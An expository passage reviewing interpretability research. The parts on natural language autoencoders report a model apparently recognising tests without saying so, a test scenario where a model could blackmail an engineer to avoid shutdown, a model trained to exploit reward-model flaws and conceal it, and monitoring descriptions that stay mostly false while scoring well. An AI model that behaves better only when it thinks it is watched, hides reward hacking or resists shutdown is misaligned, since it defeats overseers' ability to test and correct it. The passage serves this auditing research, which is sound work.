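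An individual would probably do worse with these sentences than the table suggests. The researchers averaged about 11 ratings for each photograph in the test set, whereas an overseer working alone has one. Two people's grooming ratings of the same photograph had a correlation of only 0.14.

To find out whether the features were new to experts, Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff members of a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide. Apart from race, nobody mentioned the defendant's appearance. After seeing pairs of real mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. These practitioners also made 360 predictions from mug shots, with an R² of 0.0165, while the network scored 0.0166 on the same cases. Combining the two sets of predictions raised the R² to 0.0338, slightly more than the sum, so the practitioners and the network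 had used largely different information. The sample is small and grooming was not entirely new to the practitioners, but this is better evidence of novelty than a literature search alone.

The researchers also set aside 19,009 arrests and didn't use them until a journal had accepted the article. Their main findings held for these arrests too. The set included 4,759 arrests from the last six months of the records, when judges jailed only 15.2% of defendants, so the check covered some change over time. But all the arrests came from one county.

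These tests show that the features predict decisions, but not that they influence them. In a separate experiment, participants acted as judges and saw criminal records next to faces that the researchers had altered at random. They were more likely to jail people whose faces looked less well-groomed or less heavy. This is evidence that the features influenced the participants, but real judges might behave differently.

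### Fat tissue next to colon tumours

Doctors look at stained slices of a tumour under a microscope to estimate how dangerous it is. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues trained a model to make such estimates in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), using 27,300 slides from 3,652 cases of stage II and III colorectal cancer. Its predictions of five-year survival had AUCs of 0.70 and 0.69 on two further sets of 1,239 and 738 cases. Adding the model's score also improved predictions based on nine features from patients' medical records and pathology reports.

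Work on such models drew attention to the tumour adipose feature, in which tumour cells lie among or next to fat. Researchers identified it by having software group small image patches that looked alike, then examining a group to work out what its patches had in common. The description is short enough for a pathologist to look for the feature without the model.

Studies in other patients support the connection. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* covers more than 4,000 patients from four international cohorts. Patients whom deep learning had classed as high-risk more often had tumours in direct contact with fat cells. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, treat this contact as a biomarker that people can also observe.

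A related feature appeared when researchers predicted a different outcome, spread to the lymph nodes. In *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, the group of patches most strongly associated with this spread showed fat and inflammatory cells, with occasional tumour cells. Another team had already found inflamed fat to be highly predictive in cancers that had grown less deeply into the bowel wall. This agreement suggests that the fat is more than a sign of how deep a tumour has grown. The biological reason for the connection is still unclear.

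These associations don't measure the recovered signal. To measure it, pathologists would have to score new slides for the feature without seeing the model's predictions, and researchers would have to compare the AUC of those scores with the model's 0.70. A feature can be common in the high-risk group and still account for little of the model's accuracy, especially if other features carry the same information. The risk scores in the four cohorts also rose with several signs doctors already used, including spread to the lymph nodes and how abnormal the tumour cells looked.

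The evidence that the feature was new to experts is also indirect. The model improved on nine established features, so it must have used information they don't capture, but that information may not have come from the fat.

### Sentences from a sparse autoencoder

In the mug shot and tissue slide studies, people had to look at images and name what they saw. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method that automates the whole process for text. It takes texts with a known outcome, such as restaurant reviews with star ratings, and produces short statements about what predicts the outcome. The method has three steps.

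**Learning features.** An embedding model first turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The individual numbers have no plain meaning. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, rewrites the embedding e as a list of features a and then tries to rebuild the embedding from them:

a = ReLU(TopK(W₁(e − b₀) + b₁))

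ê = W₂a + b₂

W₁, W₂ and the b terms are parameters. TopK keeps the k largest features and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. Training mainly reduces the squared distance between the original embedding e and the rebuilt one, ê. The restaurant reviews had 1,024 features, and each review could use 32 of them.

The limit on features makes them readable. A review mentions only a few of the many things reviews can mention, so the network can rebuild embeddings efficiently if each feature stands for one of those things, such as high prices. This step doesn't use the outcomes.

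**Selecting features.** A regression then predicts the outcome y of each of the N texts from its features. It chooses the weights β to minimise

(1/N) × Σ (y − a·β)² + λ × Σ |β|

The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises nonzero weights. Increasing λ drives more weights to exactly zero. Movva and colleagues adjusted λ until the regression kept 20 features. For outcomes with two values, they used the corresponding penalty for probabilities.

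The language model GPT-4o described each feature by comparing ten texts that activated the feature strongly with ten that activated it weakly, then proposing a concept present only in the strongly activating texts. It made three proposals per feature. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then marked which of 200 texts contained each concept, and the method kept the concept whose marks best matched the feature's activity.

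A mathematical result connects the last two steps. Let f record whether a feature is active and c whether its description applies to a text. S is the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the feature or concept, for outcomes between 0 and 1. Then

S(c) ≥ S(f) − δ

where

δ = (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) / (the smaller of P(c = 0) and P(f = 0))

Precision is how often the feature is active when the description applies, and recall is how often the description applies when the feature is active. Suppose the feature and its description each occur in 5% of texts, and the feature separates outcomes by 0.30. If precision and recall are both 0.9, δ is about 0.11, so the description must separate outcomes by at least 0.19. If they are both 0.79, the guaranteed separation falls to about 0.08. So even when a feature predicts outcomes well, a mediocre description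 of it can have almost no guaranteed separation.

Small differences in wording matter in practice too. Movva and colleagues generated ten descriptions for each of 20 features of restaurant reviews. The descriptions that best matched the features reached an R² of 0.76 together, while the worst ones reached 0.61. Two descriptions of one feature both sound like reasonable things to find in a review, but the one about disputes over bills or refunds had an R² of 0.10 on its own, while the one about the restaurant trying to deal with a complaint had an R² of 0.003.

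The main test used three collections of text. At each step, the researchers measured how well a regression could still predict the outcome.

| Texts and outcome | Accuracy of the 20 sentences | Main loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of news headlines: which got more clicks? | AUC 0.69 | 0.08 of AUC when features replaced the embeddings |
| Restaurant reviews: how many stars? | R² 0.76 | 0.06 of R² when sentences replaced the 20 features |
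| Speeches in Congress: which party? | AUC 0.70 | When 20 features replaced all 4,096 |

For the restaurant reviews, the 20 features must have had an R² of about 0.82 before the language model described them. The sentences therefore kept about 93% of the features' signal, and little had been lost in earlier steps. For the headlines, the embeddings must have had an AUC of about 0.77 if the later steps lost nothing, so the sentences recovered at most about 71% of the signal. For the speeches, describing the features did not reduce accuracy.

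These shares are much higher than those for the mug shots, probably because the material was already in words. A reviewer who gives one star usually explains why, so a sentence such as "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" is close to what the reviewer wrote. The full model used for comparison was also only a simple regression on the embeddings. A larger network trained directly on the texts might predict better, which would lower every share.

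Movva and colleagues tested all 60 sentences on texts they had held back. They counted a sentence as a success if it still helped predict the outcome alongside the other 19, by more than chance would plausibly explain. Forty-five passed, while none of three other methods had more than 24 pass. But GPT-4o-mini decided which sentences applied to which texts, so the test doesn't show how well people could apply them.

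The researchers judged novelty by comparing their results with earlier studies. For the speeches, they took 300 phrases that a well-known study had linked to one party or the other. These phrases predicted the party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 sentences from a longer run of HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.74. For the headlines, adding 15 sentences to the five hypotheses of an earlier study raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.70. All 15 still helped with prediction when the regression included the earlier hypotheses.

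This shows that the sentences contain information that the earlier lists lacked, but an expert might already have known it. For example, one sentence states that Democrats are more likely to criticise tax breaks for the wealthy, which any political scientist would expect. It would have been a stronger test to ask experts for their predictions before showing them the sentences, roughly as Ludwig and Mullainathan did with the legal staff.

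Movva and colleagues also ran tests with known answers. In one, they marked Wikipedia articles from five categories as positive and checked whether the method could identify the categories. It identified two exactly. For roads in the northeastern United States, it proposed New York State routes, which is too narrow, and for battles since 1800 it proposed historical battles in general. A description can also sound right to a reader and still sort cases badly. "Hurricanes or tropical storms" counted as an exact match for a category on Atlantic cyclones, but when GPT-4o-mini used this description to sort articles, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.52 out of 1.

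### The part that stays unnamed

These methods may recover only what is easy to name. The mug shot results fit this concern, since the named features missed about half of the network's signal. Movva and colleagues' method could have the same bias at an earlier stage, because it keeps only what a limited number of mostly recognisable features can express. That step lost the most accuracy in the headline data, although the researchers suspect that they had too few headlines to train a larger autoencoder.

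But the missing half may consist of features nobody has named yet. Ludwig and Mullainathan stopped after two features because they only wanted to show that the procedure could be repeated. The second feature, a heavy face, predicted the judges' decisions better than the first, grooming (R² of 0.0042 against 0.0021), which we would not expect if people named the most useful features first. The speeches also suggest there was more to name, since the only loss came from keeping just 20 features.

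More rounds would show how much of what the model has learned can be named, but each round with mug shots requires defendants who match on every feature named so far, and these matches become harder to find as the list grows. The remainder could also consist of thousands of tiny effects that people could name individually but not combine. Comparing a model that follows written instructions with one whose weights have been changed by training gives another estimate of what words leave out.

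The recovered share also depends on which cases researchers use to measure it. The white-pixel rule recovers all the signal in a set of photographs where every husky stands on snow. In the speeches, one of the sentences that best predicted a Republican speaker was that the text contains the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans held the majority in that Congress, so the phrase probably indicates which party was running the Senate's business, and it could easily predict a Democratic speaker after Democrats win a majority. A person who knows how the Senate works can see this weakness from the sentence, but it would be much harder to catch in an unnamed feature.

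If people answer the cases in D* using the sentences alone, they lose the accuracy that the unnamed part would add. Using only grooming and heavy faces, for example, lowers the AUC from 0.625 to 0.553. If the model answers the cases, it keeps its accuracy, but the unnamed part still affects its answers and nobody has judged whether that part is sensible. Recovering 90% of the signal would be impressive if people are answering, but could still be inadequate if the model is.

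Some patterns may have no adequate description in existing words. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that their procedure can't produce wholly new concepts, because participants have to name what they see. The lymph node researchers concede that a precise definition covering every patch in a group might not be possible. Pathologists might still learn to recognise such a group from examples. Researchers have tried this approach with chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself.

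## Teaching model knowledge through examples and new words

Chess coaches often teach an idea through a set of puzzles that share it, without defining it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used this method to teach ideas from AlphaZero to four of the world's best players. AlphaZero plays far better than any person. It learned without seeing a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. Schut and colleagues looked instead for concepts that people don't have.

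### Concepts as directions in the activations

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates how good each move in a position is and who is winning. The search uses these estimates to try out lines of play, and AlphaZero plays the first move of the most promising line.

Each layer of the network turns a position into a list of activations, z. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as another list of the same length, v, which gives a direction in the space of activations. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives v·z, which measures how strongly the concept is present in the position.

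To find v without human labels, the researchers compared the line AlphaZero chose with a worse line from the same search. Write z⁺ and z⁻ for the activations along the better and the worse line, and t for the number of moves played so far. They looked for the v that minimises

Σ |vᵢ|

subject to

v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t up to the end of the line

Under this condition, v represents something that the better line has more of at every step. Minimising the sum sets most entries of v to zero, so the concept depends on only a few activations. As written, a list of zeros would also satisfy the condition, so a working version needs an extra requirement, such as a minimum gap between the two sides. When AlphaZero chooses a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers also added worse lines that branch off a few moves later, because each extra condition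 leaves fewer directions that fit by accident.

They applied this to positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, enough to score about 60% against the weaker one. A disagreement between the versions probably involves something AlphaZero learned late in training. The method can still miss a lot, because a concept may not correspond to a single direction and a plan may rely on several concepts at once.

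### Which concepts are teachable and new

Most directions found this way are useless for teaching, because they describe a single position or something players already know. The researchers therefore tested each direction on another AI before showing anything to people. They collected prototypes, which are positions where the better line scores higher on v than the worse line at every step. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the final version's move choices on some prototypes and tested it on the rest.

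A student can improve only because its teacher is stronger, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these students improved much less. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that otherwise takes 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. This teaching stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

To check for novelty, the researchers fed the network positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own. In one late layer, the activations for AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those for the human games spanned 7,857. For each candidate v, they then measured how well the k main directions from each set could reproduce it:

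novelty of v = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero directions

They kept v only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters.

The choice of late layers has some support from another chess model. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) found that the model's early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which are responsible for its best play, accuracy fell to 50–65%.

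But the novelty score compares AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games, which don't show everything grandmasters know. A player may know an idea but reject it as too risky. Checking whether strong players miss the moves is a better test of novelty.

### The study with four grandmasters

The four players were in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, and all were current or former world champions. Because their time was limited, each studied a different set of three or four concepts, 13 in total. The study had three phases:

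1. Each player solved four puzzles per concept, 12 or 16 in all.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts, again about four for each.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random. They never told the players which puzzles belonged together or described any concept to them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

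| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The article gives the last change as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16, the count in the preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.)

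All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If teaching had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. The article reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably real, but its size is much less certain than the article suggests.

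Even a real gain might not come from learning these particular concepts. With so few puzzles, the second set could well have been slightly easier. Schut and colleagues also point out that the teaching may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with players who routinely look for such moves, but they don't know how large the effect was. They call the study a proof of concept.

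The AI students had a comparison group that learned from random positions, but the grandmasters had none. The researchers could have added a control without recruiting more world champions, of whom there are very few, by including puzzles for an untaught concept in both tests. If a player improved as much on those puzzles as on the taught concepts, the player would have learned from the prototypes only that AlphaZero often plays strange moves.

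The puzzles do suggest that there was something to learn. In one, most players would continue a promising attack on Black's king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it's the only plan that keeps White's advantage. In another, a grandmaster made the natural move of developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5, where Black can chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, and a later queen sacrifice works only because of this weakness.

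The bishop puzzle belongs to a concept on which one player improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, often by placing pieces better, but this description fits a great deal of good chess. They concede that it may be unclear exactly what the examples have in common or why they should form a distinct concept. They also found links to the known concepts of controlling space and recapturing pieces, which narrow it down only slightly.

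### Coining words for machine concepts

Chess players use words such as "fork" and "pin" for ideas that would otherwise take a sentence or two to explain. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining similar words for machine concepts. A good word is general enough to be useful in many situations and specific enough to be informative, and people can combine it with words they already have.

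They also think new words would keep researchers from reading familiar ideas into unfamiliar systems. OpenAI researchers found a single activation that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded researchers that the model's concept probably differs from ours in systematic ways.

An overseer who reads a hypothesis about "sentiment" will judge it by what they know about sentiment, and will be misled if the neuron tracks something else. A coined word avoids this problem, but the overseer has no basis for judging the hypothesis until they learn what the word covers.

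Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept if the description is long enough, but they compare relying on such descriptions to having a conversation about houses without the word "house". If a description exists, people can already judge it, and a new word mainly saves time. Concepts that nobody has managed to describe are harder. A new word lets people refer to such a concept, but as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, being able to refer to it doesn't mean understanding it.

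### What the new words taught, and to whom

A language model has an embedding, or list of numbers, for each word it can read. Hewitt and colleagues added a word by training a new embedding for it and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Each training example paired a request containing the new word with two responses, one that had the desired property and one that lacked it. They tried three words on Google's language model Gemma.

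One new word stood for keeping to a required length. On test requests for 400 to 1,000 words, Gemma always missed the range when the request used the ordinary word "ensure", but often met it with the new word. Another new word stood for variety. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it mostly said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number, compared with 69% for ten random guesses. Adding the new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

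The third word was meant to teach people one of the model's ideas, what Gemma counts as a good response, whereas the first two taught the model human ideas. The researchers had Gemma score its own responses and trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe, with the new word in place of "good", Gemma gave an effusive one. When they asked for an "extremely not good" one, it refused to give a recipe, and it had often given refusals its lowest scores. Responses to the two kinds of request averaged 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. A reader can learn something about Gemma from this, but nobody tested whether people could then predict its scores.

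In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) went further and asked the model to explain its new words. They trained words for seven simple properties in a small version of Gemma, using 700 questions with three responses each. They then asked Gemma 12 questions about each word, such as what kind of responses it describes. A larger model, Gemini, summarised the answers as an instruction. The researchers tested this instruction by substituting it for the new word and measuring whether Gemma's responses still had the property. They tested one-word synonyms generated by Gemma in the same way.

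The table shows how far each version moved Gemma from its usual behaviour (0%) to the behaviour in the training examples (100%).

| Property of the responses | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 23% |
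| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The descriptions did surprisingly well, given that the training included only examples of the behaviour and no descriptions of it. But a description that works on a model may still mislead a person. The one for wrong answers is an instruction to be enthusiastic and confused or brief and unhelpful, and often to give a random word or string of characters. Gemma's responses to it were even more wrong than the training examples, which is why the figure was 127%. Someone who read the description would expect gibberish and might not recognise an ordinary factual error as what the word meant.

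Some synonyms, which Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, wouldn't help a person. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word meaning "one sentence". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its responses shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of Gemini's answers from 37 sentences to 4. The two models share a meaning that an English speaker wouldn't guess, so a synonym's success with a second model isn't evidence that people would understand it.

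Most of these properties were ordinary human concepts that the researchers had chosen in advance. One exception was a word for responses to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference response, a property few people would have any feel for. Gemma produced such a response 67% of the time with the new word, and 28% of the time with five examples instead. Gemma therefore learned something about which responses Gemini assigns higher probability to, without people learning it too.

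Programs and language models did the scoring in all these experiments. The experiments show that people can teach models new words, and that models can sometimes describe the words. Researchers could test whether people had learned a new word by showing them responses written with and without it, then having them sort new responses. Participants in the mug shot study learned from pairs of faces in much the same way.

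### Solving a position without knowing why

Suppose a grandmaster studies the prototypes and then reliably finds AlphaZero's moves, but can only say that they feel right. She can apply what she has learned without the model, which is one requirement for a readable hypothesis. If her moves start to lose, others can tell that something is wrong. But she can't state what she has learned, so no one can judge whether it is plausible, and a lost game wouldn't refute any particular claim.

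The grandmaster study provides little evidence about such a player, because in the preprint a right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong. The players also wrote down their thinking, which suggests that a person can evidently have a reason for every answer and still be unable to say what the answers have in common. One player explained that a quiet queen move keeps a knight out of e4 and protects f4. This is a good reason for one move, but not a general hypothesis about when such moves work, which even the researchers had trouble stating.

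In learning the prior, people must supply a prior and a likelihood for each hypothesis. The grandmaster can supply something like the likelihood by looking at a position and estimating how likely each move is to be right. But she can't supply the prior, because she doesn't know what the hypothesis is. That leaves only the fit to D, which could not distinguish between the two husky rules.

Two people could learn to recognise huskies from those photographs, one by the wolf-like face and the other by the snow. Both could sincerely report that the animal just looks like a husky. An overseer who could read their rules would immediately reject the one based on snow. Without the rules, she would discover the problem only when they were shown a husky on grass, and only with help from someone who knew the right answer.

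In practice, most people would probably learn the face, because the human prior influences what they learn from examples even if they never state a hypothesis. This is an advantage of teaching people instead of training another network. But it depends on people having good instincts about the subject, and the AlphaZero puzzles were hard because the right moves went against the players' instincts. One player called an idea useful but "not natural". When knowledge is truly new, the same instincts may lead people to misread the examples, and a person who can't state what she has learned is unlikely to notice the mistake.

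The source of the examples matters too. The grandmasters learned to agree with AlphaZero, which is reasonable because it plays much better than they do. On D*, nobody has shown that the model can be trusted in this way. If an overseer learns from the answers of a classifier that relies on snow, she may learn to rely on snow too, and her agreement with the classifier would then be worthless as a check. Teaching her only with cases from D would keep her from copying the model's mistakes, but she could still learn shortcuts that work throughout D.

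Unstated skill is also hard to share, and it is hard to know where it applies. Someone who has read that huskies look like wolves can guess that malamutes will cause similar errors. The grandmaster can't work out in the same way whether her new sense applies to endgames if all the prototypes came from earlier in the game. If two trained overseers disagree about a case, neither can give a reason the other can examine. They can only compare their past results, and anyone else would need the same training before giving an opinion.

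Coining a word for a concept could help a little. If several players learned the same concept and agreed on which new positions contain it, they could use the word to make claims, for example that the concept matters less once the queens are gone. Other people could judge and test such a claim even if nobody could define the word. But the players' agreement would be good evidence only if they had not all learned the same shortcut from the same examples.

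## Whether a description is true of the model

A description of what a model has learned helps an overseer check the model only if the description is faithful, meaning it matches what the model computes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) define an explanation of an internal state as faithful when it correctly describes the state's causal role in producing the output.

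Researchers asked Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered Austin. The model may have first worked out that the state was Texas, or it may have memorised that Austin goes with questions about Dallas and capitals. To test the first explanation, the researchers suppressed the internal feature that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with one for California. The model then answered Sacramento, as we would expect if that explanation is true.

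Different explanations can predict the same answer, so predicting a model's answers correctly doesn't make an explanation faithful. An explanation can also sound right without being faithful. Psychologists have asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the faces, and then asked them to explain their choice. Many participants didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The psychologists could tell only because they had recorded the original choice separately.

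A description can be true of a model even if it is unfounded as a claim about the world. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports signs that the model represented a writer as a native Russian speaker before anything in the message suggested it. This was unfounded as a claim about the writer, but it appears to be true of the model. It led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

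### Labels for single features

HypotheSAEs applies sparse autoencoders to text embeddings. Researchers also use them to split a language model's activations into features, which they label in much the same way, from the texts in which each feature is most active. They score a label by how well a language model can use it to predict the feature's activity in other texts.

Šekrst and Geld point out that this score can't distinguish a label for what the feature responds to from a label for something that usually occurs with it. In a collection of company emails, for instance, the label "bad news" could score highly for a feature that responds to "thank you for your patience". The label would then fail on hospital letters. An experiment like the one with Texas can expose this mistake, but it takes much more work per feature.

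*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to write a label directly from the feature's direction in the activations, without using example texts. This could make labelling quicker, but someone still has to check whether the labels are right.

The 2023 FIND benchmark tested automatic descriptions on functions whose behaviour the researchers already knew. The descriptions captured a function's overall behaviour but missed local details. For example, a description might correctly state that a function doubles its input but omit a narrow range where it returns zero, and an overseer may care most about that exception.

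### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes a whole activation at once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic build one from copies of the target model, the model they want to understand:

1. The target model processes a text, and the researchers record its activations h at one point in the text and one layer of the network.
2. A copy called the verbaliser receives h in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a description.
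3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activations.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary fitting. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, as training makes the descriptions that led to better reconstructions more likely. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

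FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. FVE works like R² for activations, where 0 is no better than always guessing this average and 1 is perfect.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a piece of text. This initial training gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style it learned from the summaries. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

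To test whether the descriptions had also become more informative, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tasks for which they could predict what the activations would contain. The descriptions improved on these tasks during training for all three models, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task for Opus 4.6. They expect that a language model would do well on all five tasks by reading the original text, so the results can show that an NLA is improving without showing that one is needed.

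Editing the descriptions provides stronger evidence. In one example, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the verbaliser's text suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. When this change was large enough, the line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This might only mean that the edit made the word "mouse" more likely. In another example, the model had been giving even numbers when asked for odd ones, because its instructions contained a reward for even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd numbers, even though the edit didn't mention any odd numbers. However, this example is less reliable because the researchers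 couldn't reproduce the model's original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

### Using the descriptions in audits

Developers test models in simulated situations, such as one where a model could blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Good behaviour in such a test means less if the model recognises that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without saying so in writing. They took 50 random points from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description at any of those points referred to a test.

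Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in 10 of 16 evaluations, the autoencoders' descriptions indicated that the model suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own writing. The rate was 26% for a well-known coding benchmark and 16% for a test of destructive actions, compared with less than 1% for real conversations on Anthropic's website.

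Nobody can directly check whether a model has recognised a test, so the researchers changed things that should affect whether it does. The rate rose when they pushed the activations towards a direction associated with testing and fell when they pushed the other way. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. They are right, but the distinction may matter less to an overseer than it seems, because if a model behaves better whenever a prompt looks artificial, the test results are misleading whether or not the model has anything like a concept of being tested.

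In another experiment, researchers trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. It picked up habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent then tried to find the motive behind these habits. Without access to the training data, it succeeded only 12–15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The NLA helped the agent connect the habits to their cause but did little to help it find more habits.

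A model may have a problem even if its descriptions contain nothing suspicious. In the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own writing did, probably because the 50 points were rarely in the relevant passage. In the experiment on hidden motives, an NLA for a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the reward models. An NLA also writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation, so checking every point in a long transcript is impractical.

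### Good reconstructions from false statements

Descriptions often contain false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that in Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about entities such as people and places, and 24% of claims about other details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several points in a text.

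Šekrst and Geld explain why a description can be false even when it allows a good reconstruction. For example, someone might describe a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the state from the words alone, so the claim about what the model is deciding could be false without lowering the score.

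*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how false descriptions can be while still allowing good reconstruction. The researchers used Anthropic's code to train two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's usual summaries, and the other from summaries in which they had asked Claude to make every statement about the text false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts.

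| | Started from ordinary summaries | Started from false summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before the main training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after it | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims before the main training | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

An NLA can therefore reconstruct activations almost as well with descriptions that are 99.3% false. Training on reconstruction also made the ordinary NLA less truthful. Both versions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain much of the score, since another NLA with only the paragraph about the last word reached 0.67. These rates may not apply to larger models, because this model is small and the NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more truthful despite a lower FVE of 0.61, but FVE clearly doesn't measure how truthful an NLA is.

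Training removes some nonsense. When the researchers ended each of Claude's summaries with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the demand disappeared from the NLA's descriptions within 100 training steps. A sentence that never changes takes up space and doesn't help the reconstructor recover a particular activation, but a false statement can still help if it varies with the text.

Another test changes one claim at a time. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, replaced each with a false alternative, and found that the reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The true figure is probably higher, because the method detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. Dingeto also found that simple readers trained on the activations could recover the general subject about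 three times as well as specific facts. The verbaliser may therefore be generating many of the false details to fill in what the activation doesn't contain.

An overseer often has to choose between two descriptions that differ in one important detail. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether the reconstructor could be used to make this choice, by selecting the description whose reconstruction was closer to the real activation. This method selected the right description over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it selected the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, which includes chance.

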